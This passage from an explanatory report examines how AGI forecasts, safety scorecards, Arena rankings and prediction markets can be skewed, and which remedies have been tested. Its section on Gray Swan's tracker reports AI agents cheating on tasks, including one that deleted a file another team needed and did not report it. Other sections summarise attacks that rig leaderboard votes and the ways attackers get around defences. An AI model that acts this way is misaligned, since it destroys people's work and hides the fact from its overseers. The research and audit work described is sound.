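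It makes no difference whether the recruits say 2030 or 2027, because a median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. The recruits move the median further when the other respondents disagree more. If the original 60 had all answered between 2031 and 2040, six for each year, the ten recruits would have moved it by only half a year. Larger surveys are also harder to shift. In a survey of 2,778 people whose answers ran evenly from 2031 to 2090, moving the median by five years would take 463 early recruits.

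People who don't answer can have the same effect as recruits. If the ten specialists who would have given the latest dates ignore the invitation, the median of the remaining 50 answers is also between 2055 and 2056. The organisers know how many people didn't answer, but not what they would have said.

The wording of the question can change the answers, and whoever reports them can choose which figure to use. A quarter of the original 60 specialists expect AGI by 2045, and half expect it by 2060. Both statements are true, but a headline with 2045 sounds much more urgent.

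### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a three-year-old survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, published it in January 2024. They wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered. The survey can't show whether the other 85% hold similar views. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field.

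Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to estimate when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

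Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because businesses also have to adopt the technology, but both groups in the survey had instructions to ignore adoption and consider only feasibility. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Others may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing a list of tasks than replacing a surgeon.

The review also describes the 2047 milestone in two ways. One passage defines it as machines outperforming humans at every task, which is what the survey asked about. Another defines it as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person, a much easier target that an older survey had used. Someone who read only the second description would think AI researchers expected slower progress than they did.

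Questions about extinction produced a similar contradiction. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked a different group how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher. Writers can quote either number from the same survey, depending on whether they want to reassure or frighten readers.

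These are framing effects, changes in answers caused by the wording, and the evidence for them is strong because the wording was randomly assigned. It isn't evidence that anyone chose the wording to get a particular date. Grace and colleagues used several versions to measure the effect and published all the results.

### What the newest expert panel says

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The panel surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

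The panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
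- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, under which the system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what the experts were predicting.

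The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. It also asked in which year this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

The article's heading gives 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI, but omits the assumption that AGI will arrive. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. If the chance rises steadily between the published figures, it would reach 50% around 2057 or 2058. This suggests that omitting the assumption makes the date look seven or eight years earlier, though the calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

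The event in the question also depends on who is on the panel. If the institute recruited many new members who were more willing to call a system AGI, the panel could reach a majority sooner with no change in the technology.

A panel's large advantage over separate surveys is that researchers can follow the same people. In its first and eighth surveys, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New recruits can't explain that rise, but the comparison leaves out people who left the panel.

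The same answers can also be reported more dramatically. The share of those experts whose most likely level was 8, a "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. That shift from a minority to a majority sounds much larger than a 0.2 change in the average. Most individual changes were small. Across the returning participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

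Timing can also matter within a single survey. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that had very different information from those who answered earlier.

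Some evidence exists on how accurate such forecasters are, but only for short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This is a reason not to prefer one group's date for AGI just because its members are called experts or superforecasters, but it doesn't show that either group can predict an event decades away.

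Other surveys are open to anyone, including one that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs each year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, says the survey helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who already find that idea interesting are presumably more likely to respond. Their answers may still be good forecasts, but they aren't a sample of expert opinion.

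### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI system in 2027 and a general one in 2030, two decades before the expert panel's date. Part of the difference comes from what counts as AGI. The weak version requires a single system to pass a form of Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and quickly learn an old Atari game. For the general version, the system must pass a longer Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

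Sarma and colleagues explain why this tends to produce early dates. A forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, so it replaces a broad idea with a short list of achievements, which is easier to complete than everything people mean by AGI. But a list can also delay a date, because if nobody tests a single system on all four parts of the weak version, the question stays open even if several systems could pass.

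The criteria probably don't explain the whole gap, because the Metaculus target isn't easier in every respect. Its general version includes building a model car, while the expert panel's definition is limited to non-physical work. Some of the gap probably comes from who is answering. Sarma and colleagues think that people who use forecasting sites may be a particular kind of technologist. They also report that the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

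Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. With 1,800 forecasters, roughly the number on the weak AGI question in July 2026, the newest forecast gets about 1.2% of the total weight, more than 20 times an equal share. The newest 57 or so forecasts together get half the total weight.

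This rule is useful because many people forecast once and never return, so a plain median would respond to news very slowly. But the rule also makes the number of forecasters a poor guide to how hard the date is to move. Ten new members who all entered extremely early dates would hold about 11% of the weight. In July 2026, the site showed a median of September 2027 and a range starting in September 2026. If that range covered the middle half of the combined forecast, the ten newcomers would have moved the median about three months earlier. Their influence would then fade as other people updated. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

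The Information found an even split on Manifold between AGI arriving before and after 2036. Like any market, Manifold weights people by how much they bet, so the split reflects the amount of play money bet on each side rather than the number of people.

### A warning about distorted markets

In the same review, published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may have reasons to distort market prices so as to influence beliefs about timelines. They add that thin markets on distant events are particularly easy for rich participants to manipulate.

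They offer no example of this happening, and no trading data or experiment to support the warning. It is a reasonable inference from incentives and from the long wait for payment, which discourages others from correcting a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold can't confirm or refute it, because it left out contracts with very distant dates. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of the review and that people checked and revised it, so sentences without a reference deserve some extra caution.

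A company that wants people to expect AGI soon can also just say so, which is easier. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Such statements can reach experts too. In a 2025 survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked how likely AI was to solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed it. The statement may have persuaded the first group, or people who already expected fast progress may have found it more believable. Either way, a forecast that relies on a company's statement doesn't independently confirm it.

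### Seven graders and nine companies

Safety scorecards raise the same questions about who is asked, who answers and which number gets quoted. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores.

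| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Points short of the next grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | 0.04 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 0.02 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 0.29 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | 0.38 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | 0.13 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 0.05 | No |
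| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | 0.23 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | 0.37 | No |

The published grades are consistent with a company receiving a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 earned a C, down from its grade in the previous edition.

If six experts graded an area, one of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by marking it a full letter higher, which would have raised its overall score by 1/36, or about 0.028. The same change in favour of Alibaba Cloud would have put it ahead of Z.ai. Anthropic's first place was much more secure. With six graders in every area, one of them would have had to mark Anthropic about 2.3 points lower in all six areas, roughly the difference between a B and a D-, to bring it level with OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any one grader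 had that much effect.

News reports tend to use the least stable parts of the table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both companies had a D in the previous edition, and if the institute used the same grading rule then, less than 0.3 points separated them, so their earlier order was not very meaningful. Their current order is meaningful because the gap is now 0.67 points.

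Between the two editions of the index, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, one expert joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the institute's survey. Any of these changes could have affected xAI's score, as could its actual behaviour.

### How a company's silence affects its grade

The institute sent each company 35 questions about matters that are hard to find out from public documents, such as whistleblower policies and external testing. Five companies replied. A company that doesn't reply gives the graders less evidence and also scores badly on one of the 37 indicators, which records whether it answered.

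That indicator is one of ten in the information sharing area. If a grader counted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.4 points to the area score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI was 0.05 short of a D-, so it could have failed solely because it didn't answer. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either, so that can't be why xAI scored lower than Alibaba Cloud.

Another of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two of the 37 indicators therefore measure cooperation with the publisher's own projects. A company could decline to answer detailed questions or sign the statement for reasons that have little to do with how safely it builds AI, though answering the questions does make outside scrutiny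 easier.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. Scorecards are partly meant to encourage this, but a better grade may reflect better documents without any change in safety.

The index also depends on another thin signal, Arena's leaderboard, which the institute consulted on 11 April 2026 to help choose which companies to grade. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. A company's Arena rank can therefore help decide whether it receives a public safety grade.

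The Future of Life Institute's largest donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, not from an AI company. But the institute also advocates regulation of the industry it grades. A list of announcements published with its *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* includes the launch of a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and low grades help that campaign. Independent experts assign the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators and assembled the evidence.

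### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. This scorecard reports measured behaviour on 17 benchmarks instead of graders' opinions of companies' policies. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

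| Model | Cheating score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each scenario contributes up to four percentage points. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as the two Claude models that tied at 4.1%. In a scenario with five runs, cheating once adds 0.8 points, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. Adding or dropping one scenario could therefore reorder the top of the table. Faisal's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

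The large differences are much more reliable. If Gray Swan dropped any one scenario, Grok 4.7's score would still be between about 49% and 53%. The choice of the whole set of 25 scenarios could matter more, because different models might misbehave on a different set of tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that companies can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are typical.

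A reader's impression also depends on which of the 17 benchmarks an article quotes. Faisal's headline was about cheating, and so was InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The seven best models on the cheating benchmark all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another benchmark, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

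Even the cheating score is easy to misreport. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios, which can't be right because there were 25 scenarios and 62.8% of them would be 15.7. A model that cheated in one out of five runs of every scenario would score 20%, even though it had cheated in all 25 scenarios.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. Those relationships give it a reason not to offend customers. So far there is no sign that they have changed a score, and Gray Swan did publish a result showing that an Nvidia model did very badly on hidden instructions.

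### Allegations of deliberate steering

Most of the public complaints about surveys and evaluators concern emphasis or connections. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute published a blog post summarising a February 2026 survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, argues that the post left out nuance contained in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, since better AI forecasters would compete with its own. But readers can compare the summary with the report themselves, and any difference need not be deliberate.

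The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that promote independent testing. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them have close financial and staffing ties to AI companies and to charities in the effective altruism movement. For example, Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a philanthropic fund and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

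Some evaluators publish figures on such ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations, but more than a third of its revenue came from people whose wealth may depend partly on how the public sees the companies it tests.

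Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but not that they have altered a grade, a question or a forecast. Researchers could test for this by comparing how evaluators with different funders score the same models, or by giving the same evidence to two panels chosen by organisations with opposite views on regulation. Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving random groups differently worded questions, but nobody appears to have run a similar test for funding.

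## Remedies that have been tested and remedies proposed

The best evidence on any remedy comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. In August 2026, Polymarket changed how it settles those bets, and researchers compared the trading before and after.

### Averaging the settlement price

In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new one opens every five minutes. Polymarket first settled each contract on a single price reading at the close, supplied by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone holding a contract could therefore trade Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to move the closing price enough to change the outcome.

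*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, one-sided trading in the final ten seconds was about 50% higher than in the months before Polymarket listed any such contracts. The rise was largest when bettors still thought the result was close to even. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that real news had not caused it.

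The study labelled a period as manipulated if its final burst of trading, measured relative to earlier trading in that period, was among the largest 10%. When the burst went against a side that bettors gave at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The study also identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, mostly from ordinary traders. Those profits are weaker evidence, because the study picked accounts that had made at least $2,000 in those periods, which could include lucky gamblers.

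From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over 60 seconds. Suppose Bitcoin is $20 short of the level a bettor needs. Raising the price by $20 for the last ten seconds wins the bet under a single reading, but it raises the 60-second average by only $3.33. To win under the average, the bettor would have to raise the price by $120 for ten seconds, or keep it $20 higher for the whole minute while other people sell. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought, raising it six times as much costs about 36 times as much in overpayment.

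The study compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days after it.

| Measure | Single reading | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in one-sided trading in the final ten seconds | 30% | 13% |
| Final trading in close periods, relative to other periods | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
| Bursts that beat a favourite with a 90% chance or more | 27% | 2.5% |
| Such favourites losing in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
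| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in manipulated periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The success rate of the bursts was bound to fall, because the last ten seconds now count for only a sixth of the result. The change in close periods is better evidence that people stopped trying. The collapse in profits probably exaggerates the effect, since accounts chosen for past success tend to do worse afterwards even if nothing changes.

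Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute. The study found slightly more trading early in that minute, but no extra one-sided trading in close periods. It had no untouched comparison group, because Polymarket changed its other short Bitcoin contracts too. Publicity may also have discouraged some manipulators, since Bloomberg had reported the study's first version in July.

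Honest traders lost little except the chance to bet at the last moment. The share of trading that took place in the final ten seconds fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. Average trading per contract also fell, from $35,600 to $22,600, though possibly for other reasons. A platform that earns fees from trading may still resist a change that could reduce it.

Longer contracts also seem to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, settled in the same way, was associated with only a 7% rise in one-sided trading at the close. A longer contract gives the price more time to move well away from the line, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result. The study also proposes closing at a random moment or taxing trades made just before settlement, but it did not test either.

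### What averaging would do for AI contracts

Polymarket's contract on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026 has the same weakness, because Polymarket will check Arena's ranking only once. A mid-2026 copy of the contract's page showed about $10,000 of trading by 89 people.

Averaging would help less here than it did with Bitcoin, because a false vote stays in the ranking at no further cost. In the earlier example, 327 false wins would raise a model with 10,000 votes by 11 points. Suppose the model receives another 10,000 genuine votes during December. If the contract used the average of the month's daily scores, false votes cast on the last day would raise that average by about 0.2 points. The same votes cast on the first day would raise it by between 7 and 8 points, which is more than the 5.6 points they would add to a single reading at the end of the month.

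An average over the month would therefore force an attacker to act early, before it is clear which models will be close, and would give Arena more time to find the false votes. It might not increase the number of votes needed. It would also change the question, since a model released on 20 December could lead for less than half the month. Averaging over the last week would be a compromise, and Arena publishes the past rankings needed to calculate it.

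Some contracts are more exposed than the monthly ones. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* pays if any model reaches a set score at any time before the deadline. Because a brief peak is enough, an attacker can choose when to act, and a new model's lucky early score could settle the bet without any manipulation. That market had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders. Requiring the score to last a week would remove most of the advantage of a brief peak, but holders of "yes" contracts would have reason to object.

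### Style control

Arena has used style control on real votes since August 2024, so its effect on the ranking is well documented. It addresses the problem that people may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, which is separate from the problem of false votes.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, explains the method. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds four predictors: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software then finds the scores and style weights that together fit the votes best. If people choose longer answers more often than the models' scores would predict, the length weight accounts for the excess.

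LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' combined total. A 20-token difference in length is therefore about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but about 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). LMSYS then put the four measures on a common scale. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while the others ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If one unit on that scale is a typical difference, the longer of two answers from equally good models would win about 56% of the time.

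| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

These changes show that style mattered, but not that the new ranking is correct. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and style control may then discount some of the improvement as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The weights also depend heavily on what else the model includes. In LMSYS's results, the weight for lists was 0.111 without length in the model and 0.031 with it.

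Style control also corrects only for traits that someone has thought to measure. Arena later added "sentiment control" after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. In May 2026, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that it would correct for two more biases, found in a new kind of vote collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Such corrections can improve a ranking, but they also let Arena move scores by changing the method. Arena records these changes publicly, so outsiders can at least see when they happen.

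False votes still raise models on a ranking that corrects for length. When Min and colleagues repeated their simulated attack on such a ranking, the target models rose four places on average. One of them, Vicuna 7B, rose further than it had on the ordinary ranking.

Companies whose models write long, attractive answers have the most to lose from style control. The main betting contracts use scores without it, although a December 2025 contract reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes it as the leaderboard's default setting. Polymarket's June 2026 market with style control drew about $1 million, compared with $22.3 million for the main market that month. Using style control in the main market would not always make that market harder to rig. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points with style control and 11 without, so reversing its lead would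 have taken fewer false votes with style control.

### Defences against false votes

Researchers have tested defences against false votes only in simulations. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* divides an attacker's costs into three parts: building a program that recognises models, obtaining accounts, and paying for each action. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing. The attack then costs little more than the program, which the researchers built for about $440.

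Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting activity per account forces an attacker to use more of them. An attack that takes 45,000 comparisons would need 450 accounts if each could make 100. Both measures also affect honest users. The researchers suggest that a site could set the limit at the median user's activity, but this would restrict the more active half of users. People may also ask different questions if they have to identify themselves, which would change what the ranking measures.

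A site can also ignore votes on requests that someone has used before. The researchers estimate that preparing a new request and training a program to recognise the answers costs about $2.20. If every comparison needed a new request, the attack with 45,000 comparisons would cost about $99,000. If the site checked for repeats only among requests that led to votes, the attacker could repeat each request until the right model appeared and then vote. The attack needed only 696 votes, so it would cost about $1,500.

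Min and colleagues' results weaken this defence further. Their program identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on requests it had not seen in training, so an attacker may not need to retrain it for each new request. Honest people also repeat requests in Cohere's data from Arena, so a strict rule against repeats would discard some of their votes.

Another approach is to look for users with unusual voting patterns. The researchers who worked with Arena tested whether a user's choices fitted those of typical users, using a threshold that would wrongly flag about one honest user in 100. The test could catch an attacker who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include the target model, but it failed when the attacker followed the public ranking in those comparisons.

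Arena could make copying harder by publishing slightly wrong scores. In the simulation, more random error made attackers easier to catch, but it also changed the order of the models. Every reader would see a less accurate ranking, and when the leaders are close, the error could change who wins a bet.

Min and colleagues tested three defences of this kind:

| Defence | Effect in simulation | How an attacker gets around it |
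|---|---|---|
| Suspend anyone who gives the same response 100 times in a row | Removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack | Vary the responses |
| Flag unusual voting patterns | Caught some attacks | Make about 20% of votes look normal, which cut detection to 20% and the gain in rank by less than 15% |
| Discard wins by a model with less than a 30% chance | Cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven | Vote on closely matched models |

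The third defence is particularly weak near the top of the ranking. A model has a 30% chance of beating a rival about 147 points above it. Arena's leading models are separated by much less, so the filter would not remove any vote between two of them. Lower in the ranking, it would discard honest votes for weaker models and make the gaps between models look larger than they are.

Before the research began, Arena had bot protection, limits on activity and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and automated tests to check that voters are human. No published study measures how many false votes these defences stop on the live site. Even perfect bot detection would not stop someone from paying real people to vote. Arena has a commercial reason to keep voting easy, because it sells analysis of how models perform with its users.

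### Making a market more expensive to move

A sponsor can make a thin market harder to move by paying for an automated market maker. Robin Hanson designed the best-known formula for this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, it calculates

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b before trading starts, and a larger b means each purchase moves the price less. Buying "yes" shares to raise the price from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

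The formula also limits the sponsor's loss. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero, so C equals b ln 2, or about 0.69b. By the end, traders have paid the program C − b ln 2. If the event happens, the program pays out y, which is always less than C, so it loses less than b ln 2. The same limit applies if the event does not happen and the program pays out n.

| b | Outlay to move the price from 50% to 55% | Manipulator's expected loss if the true chance is 50% | Sponsor's maximum loss |
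|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $105 | $5 | $693 |
| $10,000 | $1,054 | $50 | $6,931 |
| $100,000 | $10,536 | $503 | $69,315 |

The subsidy provides less protection than its size suggests. The sponsor has to risk about 138 times as much as the manipulator expects to lose on a five-point push. To make that expected loss $10,000, the sponsor would have to risk almost $1.4 million.

A larger subsidy raises the reward for correcting a wrong price. With b at $100,000, undoing the push is worth about $500 instead of $5, which might justify an hour or two of research. The sponsor's profit or loss depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome, so a push that others fully reverse costs the sponsor nothing.

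No experiment has varied the subsidy on AI contracts to test whether this makes them harder to distort. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that a much larger market could recover more slowly.

Someone also has to pay for the subsidy. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had earned $71 in fees by June 2026, so even the smallest subsidy in the table could cost the platform far more than the contract earned. News organisations or research funders could pay if they wanted a better number, but a contract on a distant event might tie up their money for years.

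Polymarket can instead reward traders for leaving offers open, as it does on its short cryptocurrency contracts by sharing some of its fees with them. Unlike Hanson's program, which has to keep quoting a price, these traders can withdraw, and the settlement study found that they did so when manipulation was most likely. In the final seconds of close Bitcoin periods, the offers near the current price were about 64% smaller than the pattern in other periods would predict.

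### Position limits and public records

Limiting how many contracts one person can hold reduces what that person can gain by rigging the result. Suppose it costs $3,000 to change which model leads Arena just before a market settles, and doing so raises the value of each contract by 50 cents. Someone with 20,000 contracts would gain $10,000, for a profit of $7,000. A limit of 5,000 contracts would cap the gain at $2,500, so the attack would lose $500.

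The settlement study lists such limits among possible remedies but does not test them. They would do less to stop someone who wants publicity and does not need to make a profit. They also restrict traders who want to correct a wrong price. A limit works only if the platform knows who its customers are, and people on Polymarket's international site could use several anonymous accounts. Large traders and the platforms that depend on their fees would probably oppose limits.

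Public trading records let outsiders find manipulation, though they do not directly prevent it. The settlement study could follow about 243,000 accounts because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain. A month after the study's first version appeared, Polymarket announced averaging. The timing suggests the study influenced the decision, though Polymarket may have had other reasons.

Publishing account records puts traders' privacy at risk because someone may be able to link an account to a person. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that platforms could release enough data for audits without identifying accounts: past prices, total volume, net buying and selling, and any changes to a contract's rules. News organisations could demand these data in their deals with platforms. Totals would help outsiders notice an unusual price move, but only account records could show whether one trader was behind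 it. A platform that sells its prices as reliable forecasts has little reason to publish evidence that some are unreliable.

Arena's published code and data let others check its calculation, but not its decisions about which votes to discard.

### Law, exchange rules and staff policies

US law already requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to the settlement study, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's staff repeated in 2026 that this applies to contracts on events. A contract that depends on a few hundred free votes seems hard to reconcile with that standard, but there is no known ruling on a contract that uses Arena. Exchanges can certify new contracts themselves, so the exchange that will earn fees from a contract is often the first to judge whether it meets the standard.

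The law also forbids manipulating the price of a regulated contract and using deception in connection with one. Someone who cast false votes on Arena to win a bet might break the law even if their trades were honest. Proving a violation would require evidence of both the votes and their purpose, and different companies in different countries may hold the voting records and the trading accounts.

Insider trading rules for these contracts mainly cover information that someone obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. An engineer who secretly bets on an unannounced release date can fall under these rules. A company that bets on its own plans less clearly breaks them, because the information belongs to the company. Such a bet could still be illegal if the company misled other traders or tried to distort the price.

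The pending cases against Gannon Van Dyke and Michele Spagnuolo may settle how far these laws reach. If prosecutors lose, more of the enforcement could fall to the exchanges. Kalshi has suspended and fined customers who bet on inside information. Polymarket could close an anonymous account on its international site, but the owner might open another.

AI companies can act without waiting for the courts, as OpenAI did when it dismissed an employee over such bets. A rule against using confidential information requires the company to show what the employee knew, but a ban on all bets about the company or its models would require proof only of the bet. The ban would be a small burden on honest employees. Either rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts or employees' friends, and neither would stop the company itself from trying to move a price.

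### Telling readers where a number came from

Some remedies leave the signal unchanged and help readers judge it. Ibrahim and Zaki propose that journalists who quote a market price also give the platform, the wording of the contract, the time, the recent trading volume, and whether the price had just moved on unusually one-sided trading. For the AGI contract, a short version might read: "Polymarket, on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by 31 December 2026; June 2026; about $276 traded in the latest six days."

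Recent volume is more useful than the total since trading began, but wash trading can inflate it. Readers would learn more from the cost of moving the price by five points, but that cost is harder to calculate, and Ibrahim and Zaki could not estimate it for most contracts. Where the platform publishes open offers, a journalist could instead report what it would cost to buy them all.

An Arena ranking needs slightly different details: the date, the number of votes on the model, the margin of error and whether the table uses style control. "First on Arena, by 7 points, with a margin of error of 10" gives a very different impression from "first on Arena".

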